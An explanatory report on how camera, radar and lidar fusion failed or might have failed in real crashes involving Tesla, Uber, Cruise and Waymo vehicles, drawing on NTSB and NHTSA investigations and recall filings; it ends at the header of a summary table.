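If dense fog made up 1% of driving and crashes were ten times as frequent in it as in other conditions, the overall crash rate would be 9% higher than without fog. A corruption benchmark doesn't measure p(c), the share of driving done in condition c. Yu and colleagues note that the sensor faults they tested are rare on the road and that they damaged every frame on purpose, to test the detectors in an extreme case. A benchmark also doesn't measure r(c), the crash rate in condition c, which depends on speed, braking distance, other road users and, in a car with driver assistance, whether the driver is paying attention.

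Path errors are more closely related to crashes than detection scores are, but they don't measure crashes either. A path 60 cm from the one the human driver took may be just as safe, or it may clip a parked car. In their follow-up, Priyadershi and Frtunikj sort Alpamayo R1's larger deviations into severity bands. They call the top bands "high-severity" rather than catastrophic because they have no data on collisions, near misses or broken traffic rules. They propose running the model in a simulator that responds to its steering, where researchers could count collisions directly.

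## Have driver-assistance cars failed this way, and would more kinds of sensor have helped?

Detection scores don't measure how often perception errors lead to crashes, so that evidence has to come from investigations of crashes on public roads. Two US federal agencies investigated most of the cases below. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of accidents and makes recommendations but does not assign fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicles and looks for safety defects that may require a recall. The cars all had driver assistance, so the agencies examined what the driver did as well as how the car performed.

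### A trailer across the road

On 7 May 2016, a Tesla Model S drove under a truck's trailer near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering, at 119 km/h on a divided highway. The truck had come from the opposite direction and turned left across the car's lanes. Neither the driver nor the car braked, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017).

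The car's collision warning and emergency braking used a camera and a radar to recognise slow, stopped or decelerating vehicles ahead in the same lane. With the cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify as a vehicle, as long as the radar detected it too.

Requiring a camera and a radar to agree before a car brakes reduces needless braking but makes the car miss more obstacles. Suppose each sensor detects 90% of obstacles and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, and that their errors are independent. A car that brakes only when both sensors detect something responds to 81% of obstacles and brakes needlessly in 0.01% of empty scenes. A car that brakes when either sensor does responds to 99% of obstacles but brakes needlessly in about 2% of empty scenes. If glare then cuts the camera's detection rate to 20%, the second car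 still responds to 92% of obstacles, but the first responds to only 18% because it ignores anything the radar alone detects.

It is not known whether this rule mattered at Williston. In a statement after the crash, Tesla said that Autopilot had failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky, which would be a camera failure. The NTSB could not check this against images of the crash, because the only images it recovered from the car came from an unrelated event. The weather was clear, the sun was high behind the car, and a witness said that glare was not a problem. The car's data contain no sign that the system identified the truck as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. The cruise control detected no vehicle ahead during the last 95 seconds before the crash.

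The trailer was also a difficult target for radar. A trailer crossing the road moves mostly across the radar's line of sight, so it approaches the car at roughly the same speed as a road sign or bridge, and its Doppler shift does little to distinguish it from them. The damage to the car suggests that the trailer's lower edge was only about a metre above the road, so a radar low in the car's nose may have sent part of its beam under the trailer. These are inferences from how radar works, and the NTSB drew no conclusion about which sensor failed.

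#### What the investigators blamed

The NTSB found that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck" crossing the car's path. Its report discusses the warning and braking systems under "Factors Not Affecting the Crash". The NTSB said the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on the automation. Both drivers had enough time to prevent the crash. The truck driver could see about 345 m along the road, a distance the car would take 10.4 seconds to cover. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and during that time the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

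The NTSB named Autopilot's design as a contributing factor because it let the driver disengage from driving for so long. The owner's manual restricted automatic steering to highways with entry and exit ramps. The road at Williston had crossings, but the software didn't enforce the restriction and would have allowed speeds of up to 145 km/h there. The crash therefore happened outside the operational design domain in the manual, in a type of scene the braking system wasn't designed for. The NTSB recommended that manufacturers limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for.

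Other manufacturers' cars had the same limitation. NHTSA cites a research project that validated braking systems that use radar, cameras or both for rear-end collisions, but not for vehicles crossing the road or turning across it. According to the NTSB report, NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none had designed the emergency braking in its cars up to the 2016 model year for crossing traffic. NHTSA also tested the Model S and another maker's car on a track, and neither responded effectively to crossing vehicles. The agency closed its investigation in January 2017 without finding a defect.

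In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 struck another truck crossing a highway, in Delray Beach, Florida, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The two crashes show that a car with both a camera and a radar may still not brake for an obstacle that either could detect. They are only weak evidence that the sensor weights were wrong, because nothing in the environment had degraded a sensor at Williston, and if neither sensor detected the trailer there, no way of combining their data would have helped.

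### Driving on without a clear view

A later and larger NHTSA investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) concerns low visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. It steers and brakes on city streets and highways, but the driver must supervise. It relies only on cameras.

NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024, after learning of four crashes from manufacturers' mandatory crash reports. *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, from the website CarComplaints, reports that in one of them a Model Y with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. The other three involved Model 3s, and one allegedly caused an injury. The fatal crash happened in November 2023, but Tesla did not report it until 27 June 2024.

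On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed this preliminary stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) and raised the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. The opening document for the new stage, which has the same title and date, lists nine crashes and six more incidents to examine. One of the crashes killed a person, and another injured someone. The investigation covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles with FSD, whether or not they are known to have failed, up from 2,410,002 at the preliminary stage. An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, but NHTSA can also close the case without one.

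#### What degradation detection should do

The suspected defect is in what NHTSA calls FSD's degradation detection system, which should detect when the cameras' view has become too poor for FSD to drive reliably and warn the driver in time to take over. Tesla introduced the system in 2021, when its cars began to drive with cameras alone. In fog or glare, a car can miss an obstacle, and it can also fail to detect that it is likely to miss one. The investigation focuses on the second failure.

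Driver-assistance software has to respond to fog itself, well before an obstacle is in view, because a driver warned only after the cameras miss something would have too little distance to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s towards a stationary vehicle, and the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s². The car travels 45 m before braking starts and 64 m afterwards, so the driver needs the warning at least 109 m before the obstacle, or 3.6 seconds before the car would reach it at full speed. If the driver has been looking away and takes 3 seconds to react, the distance grows to 154 m. In fog with 50 m visibility, neither the cameras nor the driver could make out the obstacle that far ahead.

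NHTSA says that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. These conditions included glare and airborne obscurants, such as fog or dust. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

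On 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, Tesla began developing an update to degradation detection. Tesla later told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This estimate comes from Tesla's own analysis, though some news reports attribute it to NHTSA. The update would not necessarily have prevented those three crashes, since a warning can affect a crash without preventing it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which vehicles had it.

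#### How much nine crashes can show

The count of nine may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labeling had kept it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. NHTSA also defines reduced visibility narrowly, as conditions the car cannot clear by itself. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because the car has wipers and headlights.

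To judge whether FSD is unusually dangerous in fog or glare, we would also need to know how far it drives in them, but Tesla publishes only overall figures. According to Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026), cars using FSD in North America travelled 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision. Tesla compares this with an estimated US average of about 699,000 miles. Manually driven Teslas with safety features such as emergency braking are a fairer comparison, and they travelled about 2.1 million miles per major collision. This reduces FSD's apparent advantage from about sevenfold to between 2.4 and 2.7 times. Drivers also choose when to use FSD, so the journeys it drives may differ from those people drive themselves.

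FSD could have an overall advantage this large and still have a serious problem in low visibility. Teslas under manual control have about 0.48 major collisions per million miles, and those using FSD have about 0.19. If fog, glare and dust accounted for 1% of the miles driven with FSD, and its collision rate in them were five times the manual average, or 2.4 per million miles, these conditions would contribute 0.024 to FSD's overall rate, about an eighth of it. The overall figures therefore can't show whether FSD has such a problem.

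### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). One asks for the test records, technical documents and internal messages behind "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla had handed over at the preliminary stage of the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to changes in degradation detection and to Tesla's understanding of the limits of driving with cameras alone.

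The document is not public, and its title doesn't prove that Tesla's engineers thought removing radar was a mistake. *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, notes that the document's title could be ironic or refer to one specific technical scenario.

Other requests deal with how the car warns its driver. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asks why, and whether Tesla tested how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. Without the chime, the alert may annoy drivers less if it often appears unnecessarily, but a driver looking away from the screen can miss it. NHTSA also asks how long the software takes to recognise an obstruction after it comes into view, and how long after that the alert appears.

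Two of NHTSA's requests to Tesla suggest that the warning function can suffer from distributional shift. NHTSA asks for the size of the datasets Tesla used to train and test two programs, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust those datasets contained. It also asks for the confidence thresholds at which the programs act. If Tesla trained the programs on recorded examples, as these requests imply, an unfamiliar kind of dust or glare could mislead both the driving software and the program meant to detect its failure.

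Tesla has proposed a remedy for glare that needs no other sensor. In April 2025, it said that its new "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. The name suggests that the software uses the camera chip's raw light readings before ordinary image processing reduces their range. That could preserve faint contrast near a bright sun, but it can't restore detail where a pixel has reached its maximum reading or where fog has scattered the light before it reaches the lens. NHTSA asks Tesla to assess whether the change would have helped in each crash.

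The agency also lists fifteen public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Musk replied to a post saying that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. He wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD could drive in whiteout conditions. The statements matter to the investigation because the crash reports indicate that drivers may not have known FSD had reached its limits or that they had to intervene. A driver who believes FSD copes with fog has less reason to watch the road closely in it.

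NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer, with civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day and a maximum of about $139 million. Tesla could ask for an extension and for confidential treatment of parts of its answer. It is unclear whether Tesla met the deadline or whether the case has moved closer to a recall. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson reported further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly engaged (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026). They also asked how much the public can learn from the redacted federal records. Their report doesn't link these crashes to low visibility.

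### The dispute over radar

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would stop fitting front radar to the Model 3 and Model Y, and it later switched off the radar in older cars. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Musk's explanation: "Vision became so good that radar actually reduced SNR, so radar was turned off." SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, so Musk was claiming that radar data made the combined estimate noisier. He has also argued that sensors which disagree create ambiguity, because the software has to decide which one is right, and that cameras and a neural network should be enough because people drive with eyes and a brain.

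Jalopnik replies that a car should use technology that perceives more than people can, and that glare, fog and dust hardly affect radar. Tesla's own engineers reportedly warned that rain and sunlight would blind the cameras, but Musk overruled them, according to an Electrek report relayed by the Chinese outlet 快科技 in *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026). He also reportedly admitted in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no satisfactory radar was available. These claims are second-hand, but if the admission is accurate, the dispute is about the quality of the radar rather than the principle of combining sensors.

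Comparing cameras with human eyes doesn't help much in deciding whether to add radar. People also crash in fog and glare, and careful drivers slow down when they can't see far. At 30 m/s, even a car with perfect perception would need 64 m to stop, so it would still hit a stationary object that first became visible at 50 m. For a car that relies on cameras to match a careful human driver, its software must at least detect when visibility is short and reduce speed accordingly.

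#### When another sensor adds noise

We can compare Musk's first argument with the rule that a sensor's weight should rise and fall with its reliability. Suppose the camera's typical error in the distance to a moving car ahead is 0.5 m in clear air, and the radar's is 2 m, perhaps because it sometimes detects the wrong part of a vehicle. Low sun then raises the camera's error to 10 m and leaves the radar's unchanged. If both sensors are right on average and their errors are independent, the combined errors are as follows.

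| Sensors and weighting | Error in clear air | Error in low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 0.50 m | 10.0 m |
| Both, weighted equally | 1.03 m | 5.1 m |
| Both, with weights for clear air | 0.49 m | 9.4 m |
| Both, with weights for current conditions | 0.49 m | 2.0 m |

In clear air, adding the radar with equal weights doubles the error. An engineer who measured this could truthfully report that radar reduced the signal-to-noise ratio, but the cause would be the equal weights. With the right weights for clear air, the radar improves the estimate by only 1.5 cm, so on ordinary drives it would seem hardly worth its cost.

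The radar helps in low sun, where it reduces the error from 10 m to 2 m if the weights follow the conditions. If the weights stay at their clear-air values, the camera keeps 94% of the weight and the radar barely helps. A manufacturer with a badly weighted radar can therefore improve its cars' performance on most days by removing it, but it would also give up most of the protection that a well-weighted radar would offer when the sun blinds the cameras.

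Removing the radar avoids the ambiguity of radar and cameras disagreeing, but it doesn't make the cameras right more often. A disagreement is also a useful warning. If the radar measures a car 40 m ahead and the cameras report an empty road, at least one of them is wrong, and the software can slow down or alert the driver without knowing which. A car with only cameras gets fewer of these warnings, because fog degrades all the cameras at once.

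FSD's low-visibility crashes show what can happen when a car's only kind of sensor fails and it has no independent kind to fall back on. They are not failures of sensor fusion, because FSD has only one kind of sensor. Some of the crashes might have happened even with radar, if the software had given its readings too little weight or discarded them.

#### Why radar readings are hard to trust

Radar can lead a car to brake for harmless objects, which is the best argument for Musk's position. A moving car's radar receives echoes from bridges, signs, guardrails and metal covers in the road, and all of them approach at the car's speed, just as a stationary vehicle does. The car could use position to distinguish these objects from a stationary vehicle, but if the radar can locate an echo only to within 4°, the uncertainty at 100 m is 7 m, about two lanes. A radar that doesn't measure height also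 can't distinguish a sign above the road from a vehicle on it.

Suppose only one in 1,000 of these stationary echoes comes from an obstacle in the car's lane, and that in clear air the camera misses 1% of real obstacles and correctly reports an empty lane 99% of the time. If the radar reports an echo and the camera reports nothing, the chance of a real obstacle is about 1 in 100,000 by Bayes' rule, so ignoring the echo is reasonable. In glare that makes the camera miss 90% of obstacles, the chance rises about ninetyfold, to roughly 1 in 1,100. But a car that braked hard for every such echo would still brake needlessly more than 1,000 times for each real obstacle, and sudden braking on a highway can itself cause a crash.

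Repeated measurements would improve these odds, and so would a radar with finer resolution in direction and height. At a resolution of 1°, the uncertainty at 100 m falls to 1.7 m, less than the width of a lane. 快科技 argues that high-resolution radar is now common, so unavailability is no longer a reason to leave it out. Playtech is more cautious, noting that radar can produce stray reflections and misinterpret objects, and that it still needs careful fusion with the other sensors.

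The case for radar is much stronger when the vehicle ahead is moving, because its Doppler shift sets it apart from its surroundings. Whether radar would have helped in the crashes NHTSA is investigating therefore depends partly on whether the vehicles FSD missed were moving, which NHTSA doesn't state in either of its two summaries. Pedestrians also return a much weaker echo than cars, so radar might not have prevented the fatal crash.

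#### A system with radar

Ford's BlueCruise, a driver-assistance system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways, uses both cameras and radar. NHTSA opened an investigation of it in April 2024 after two fatal crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary vehicles at night. The agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in January 2025.

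These crashes happened in the dark, so they resemble a one-sided shift more closely than the Williston crash does. If the radar worked normally, it should have received echoes from the stationary vehicles. The software may have discarded the echoes as roadside clutter or waited for the cameras to confirm them, but we can't tell from the circumstances of the crashes alone whether it did either. Ford's BlueCruise cars had radar and still hit the vehicles in front of them, which is evidence against the view that adding radar to FSD would by itself have prevented the FSD crashes.

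#### A comparison that could settle more

Ford and Tesla cars differ in software, drivers and roads, so comparing their crashes can't isolate the effect of radar. A better comparison is within Tesla's fleet, where many cars used radar until an update switched it off. Comparing their crash rates in fog, dust and glare before and after the update would show the effect more clearly, especially alongside cars whose software did not change at the same time. But such crashes are rare, and the driving software also changed in other ways.

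Test data would be easier to interpret. In its July request, NHTSA asks Tesla for tests in reduced visibility from before and after it switched to cameras alone, and for a description of what each sensor contributed in every version of the system from 2020 to 2026. It also asks how far away the system can detect objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight. If Tesla ran the same software on the same recordings with and without radar data, the results would show how often the radar detected a vehicle that the cameras missed, and how often it would have made the car brake unnecessarily.

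## Have driverless cars failed this way?

None of the cars in the driver-assistance crashes above had lidar. Most companies developing driverless cars use cameras, lidar and radar together, so their cars are a better test of whether sensor fusion fails on real roads. When such a car hits something or drives where it shouldn't, any of four faults could be the cause. The table illustrates them with a cyclist crossing ahead.

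| Fault | What goes wrong | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | No sensor registers the cyclist | Raw sensor data |
| Misclassification | The software takes the cyclist for a parked car or for clutter | List of classified objects |
| Misprediction | The software recognises the cyclist but expects them to stop | Predicted paths |
| Bad decision | The software predicts the crossing correctly, but the car doesn't brake | Planned path and brake commands |

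Wrong sensor weights can make the software misclassify an object, or mispredict its movement if the software takes its speed from the wrong sensor. Better weights can't help if no sensor registered a cyclist, or if the software made a bad decision based on accurate estimates.

### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel to supervise the system, which was still in development. It had one lidar, eight radars and ten cameras, though some of these sensors were not in use, probably including the four close-range cameras. Uber had calibrated the sensors five days earlier, and the system reported no faults. The road was dry and lit by street lamps, and Uber had designed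 the system to operate at night.

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes in unusual detail what the software did. The distances below are estimates based on the recorded speeds.

| Time before impact | Distance | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | Vehicle (lidar) | Stationary |
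| 3.9 s | 76 m | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 74–52 m | Switches between vehicle and unknown (lidar) | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle (lidar) | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane |

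Two kinds of sensor detected the woman from about 100 m away, but the software repeatedly misclassified her and never identified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB attributes this to the design, which did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Each new classification also erased the record of her earlier positions. Software needs at least two positions to calculate an object's speed and direction. After every change of class it had only one, so it usually predicted that she would stay where she was. If the class then stayed the same for a moment, it predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally does. Neither prediction had her crossing the road. Anything moving sideways at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s covers almost 8 m in 5.6 seconds, about the width of two lanes, whether it is a person, a bicycle or something unknown. The misclassification was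 therefore so harmful mainly because the software discarded her earlier positions when it changed the label.

#### A possible fault in the fusion

The radar had estimated the woman's speed when it first detected her. When the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later, the software treated her as a new object whose speed it could not determine. Apparently it did not transfer the radar's estimate to the lidar's object. The NTSB says that the system used a "prioritization schema" that favoured some tracking methods over others and took into account how recent an observation was, but it does not give the order of priority. All the listed classifications after the first came from the lidar, and none came from the cameras.

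Among the crashes in this section, this is the closest the public record comes to showing how software ranked its sensors. Keeping the radar's estimate still might not have helped much, because the woman was walking across the radar's line of sight. After the crash, Uber changed how the system combined sensor data and made it keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changed.

#### The suppressed braking

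Uber limited the car's braking to 7 m/s² and let it increase by only 5 m/s² each second. With those limits, a car travelling at 72 km/h needs about 42 m to stop. Uber's car was still 48 m from the pedestrian 2.5 seconds before impact, so it could have stopped even if the software had correctly predicted her path only then.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her to the right. By 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and the software recognised an emergency. It then withheld braking for one second, a step that Uber called action suppression. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. After that second, even the maximum permitted braking could not prevent a collision. In that situation, the software was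 designed to sound an alert and slow the car gently instead of braking hard. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

Without the pause, the car would still have hit her. If it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact within Uber's limits, it would have hit her at about 56 km/h, because the braking would have built up too slowly. Uber later removed the pause and let braking build up four times as fast. With both changes, the impact speed would have been about 37 km/h, which is much less dangerous but still serious. The car would have needed an earlier and better prediction to stop in time.

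Uber reran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that this version classified the pedestrian correctly at about 88 m, or 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. If Uber's result is right, the sensors had recorded enough to prevent the crash. However, Uber knew which crash the new software had to handle, and because the version also contained other changes, the test doesn't show how much the new tracking rule contributed.

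The Volvo's own emergency braking was also off that evening, as it was whenever Uber's system was driving. This was partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other. Adding sensors can therefore corrupt their data before any software combines it. Uber later moved its radars to another frequency and left Volvo's braking on.

NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) identifies the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. According to the report, an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The report lists Uber's poor assessment of safety risks and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Perception errors explain why the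 car didn't stop by itself, but Uber knew that an unfinished system would make such errors and relied on one person to catch them.

### Two Cruise crashes in San Francisco

Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-car company, carried passengers in San Francisco without anyone behind the wheel. In March 2023, one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus. Cruise explained that the car had detected both halves of the bus and recognised that it could bend. As the bus pulled out, its rear half hid the front half from the car's sensors. The software kept predicting the bus's movement from the front half, which it could no longer observe, and braked too late when the visible rear half slowed. The failure was in prediction, since the sensors had registered the bus and the software had classified it correctly. Cruise updated the software in its 300 cars and filed a recall.

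On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then drove on for about 6 m with her trapped underneath. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to investigate, found that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact, so the car had started to pull over. A camera on the car's left side recorded the woman's feet and lower legs, but the software failed to classify or track her.

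The car pulled over to try to reach a minimal risk condition, the stable, stopped state that a driverless car should reach when it can't continue safely. The manoeuvre made the woman's injuries worse because the software had misjudged where she was. The crash is clearer evidence of failed perception than the collision with the bus, since one camera had recorded a person and the software did not use that footage. It is unclear whether low sensor weight was the reason. A person partly hidden under the car was also an unfamiliar sight, and a network may fail to recognise one however much influence it gives the camera. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

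### Waymo's school buses and flooded roads

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has issued several recalls. Its cars carry cameras, lidar and radar. A Waymo recall usually means a formal notice of a safety defect and a software update, because the company owns the cars and can update them remotely.

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to drive past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account and covers 3,067 vehicles. The cars at first stopped or slowed for the buses, so the software had evidently recognised them. But Waymo had designed the software to avoid obstructing buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release dated 20 August changed how it predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, it sometimes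 treated the waiting car as blocking the bus and drove on to clear the road.

The feature for making way was older than the August release and had not caused this behaviour until another part of the software began sending it different predictions. This resembles a distributional shift, except that the change came from the software rather than the street. Improving one part of the system can therefore create unfamiliar conditions for another.

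Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault, and it updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. The update may not have fully fixed the fault. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into nearly 3,000 Waymo vehicles, and most of the violations under inquiry happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

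#### Slowing down for water and driving into it

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 64 km/h speed limit. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the incident in San Antonio, Texas. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo says the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed". The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

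The software had detected the water and recognised that it might be too deep, so the car went in because of a faulty decision, not a missed detection or a misclassification. Slowing down is sensible on a shallow film of water, where the tyres might lose their grip, but it doesn't make deep water passable.

None of the car's sensors can measure the depth of standing water, so the software had to decide without knowing it. Suppose driving into deep water is 100 times as bad as stopping or turning round. The car should then stay out whenever the chance that the water is too deep exceeds 1%. It can choose safely without a better depth estimate, though one would spare it some unnecessary detours. The defect affected only faster roads, perhaps because the software gave too much weight to the danger of stopping in fast traffic. This is a guess, because Waymo's filing doesn't give the reason.

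Waymo's chronology for the recall starts with the incident of 20 April, but Traffic Technology Today reports that another empty Waymo had needed rescuing from high water on 4 April. After the 20 April incident, Waymo restricted where and when its cars could drive if faster roads were likely to flood, while it worked on a permanent remedy. The restrictions apparently didn't keep all its cars out of the water. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

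### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. By June 2026 it had recalled 3,871 vehicles because they could drive at speed into construction zones. An amended notice, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), describes 13 events. In six, all in Phoenix in April, cars passed ramp-closure signs and entered construction zones. Waymo says the cars did not recognise the signs. In the other seven, on 18 May in the San Francisco Bay Area, cars drove between the cones that closed off a lane.

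In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, passenger Elliot Slade described one such drive. He said that there were construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that the car sped up.

In the NHTSA notice, Waymo says that in the Bay Area its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. This explanation does not establish whether the main fault was in perception or decision-making. The cars drove between the cones, so their sensors probably registered the cones as objects to avoid. But a row of cones also marks a boundary, and software can locate every cone correctly and still treat the gaps between them as open, an error that more accurate lidar distances would not correct.

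Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, much as two sensors can fail together in the same fog. If one human driver misreads a closure, the next will usually get it right, but every robotaxi in a fleet that passes may repeat the error until someone intervenes.

Waymo began installing new software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. The update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. These changes to both perception and decision-making fit the two possible causes in Waymo's filing but don't show how much each contributed.

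### California's ban and two more recalls

The problem returned on 5 November 2026, when three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles on Interstate 280, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from all the state's freeways, calling them an imminent hazard to public safety. Before the cars may return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo also suspended freeway rides in other states, but it continued to serve ordinary streets and to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

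The incident on Interstate 280 involved a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave across all the lanes to slow the traffic behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan recalls that his first traffic break confused him, but he worked out that he should slow down. Even with perfect sensors, the manoeuvre is an unfamiliar situation for the software, which may have classified the police car and measured its position correctly but had no rule or example from which to infer that it should stay behind. Public statements from Waymo and the DMV don't show whether this happened.

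Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites the federal documents and reports that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave the number as 3,871, but that figure is from the June recall.

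One of the November recalls, 26E086, concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. It had no permanent remedy when it filed, so it kept its cars off freeways.

The other recall, 26E087, followed a collision on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were directing traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account. The car stopped when an officer signalled it to, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view and the junction seemed clear. The car moved off and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars for this fault on 6 November.

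The sensors had detected the officer and the software had recognised the signal to stop, but the software dropped the instruction when a lorry hid the officer, even though it still applied. Uber's software in Tempe also discarded information that was still valid. The Cruise car behind the bus made the opposite mistake and relied on an outdated prediction about the bus's hidden front. Such predictions quickly become unreliable. Software therefore has to estimate how long an observation will stay reliable, as well as how reliable it was at first.

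### Gates, chains and a power outage

Waymo issued an earlier recall in 2025 over low-speed collisions with gates and chains. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* lists it among the company's first six recalls, with others over utility poles and towed vehicles. Of the Waymo cases, this one is the most likely to involve a missed detection. A chain 2 cm thick spans only 0.06° at a distance of 20 m, so it can hang between two lidar beams, and it may barely show up in a camera image against a dark background. But the software may instead have detected the chains and discarded them as clutter, or misjudged whether a gate was open.

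Waymo's cars had a different kind of difficulty in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out. The cars are designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but Waymo said afterwards that some had sent requests to remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and that so many requests at once caused delays. Waymo later told the California Public Utilities Commission that its cars had made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area during the worst of the outage, not all of them related to junctions. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of those stops, and staff had to retrieve it in the remaining cases, of which there were fewer than 64.

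Dark traffic lights are unfamiliar to driverless cars mainly when many go out at once. One car waiting for confirmation at a dark light causes little trouble, but hundreds of waiting cars can block streets that fire engines need. Unlike the cars that entered floodwater, the cars at the dark lights were too cautious. A manufacturer that makes its software stop more readily when uncertain can expect fewer accidents like the one in San Antonio but more blockages like those in San Francisco.

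### What the records reveal about the sensors

The table gives the fault that the evidence best supports in each case.

| Case | Most likely fault | Unfamiliar situation? |
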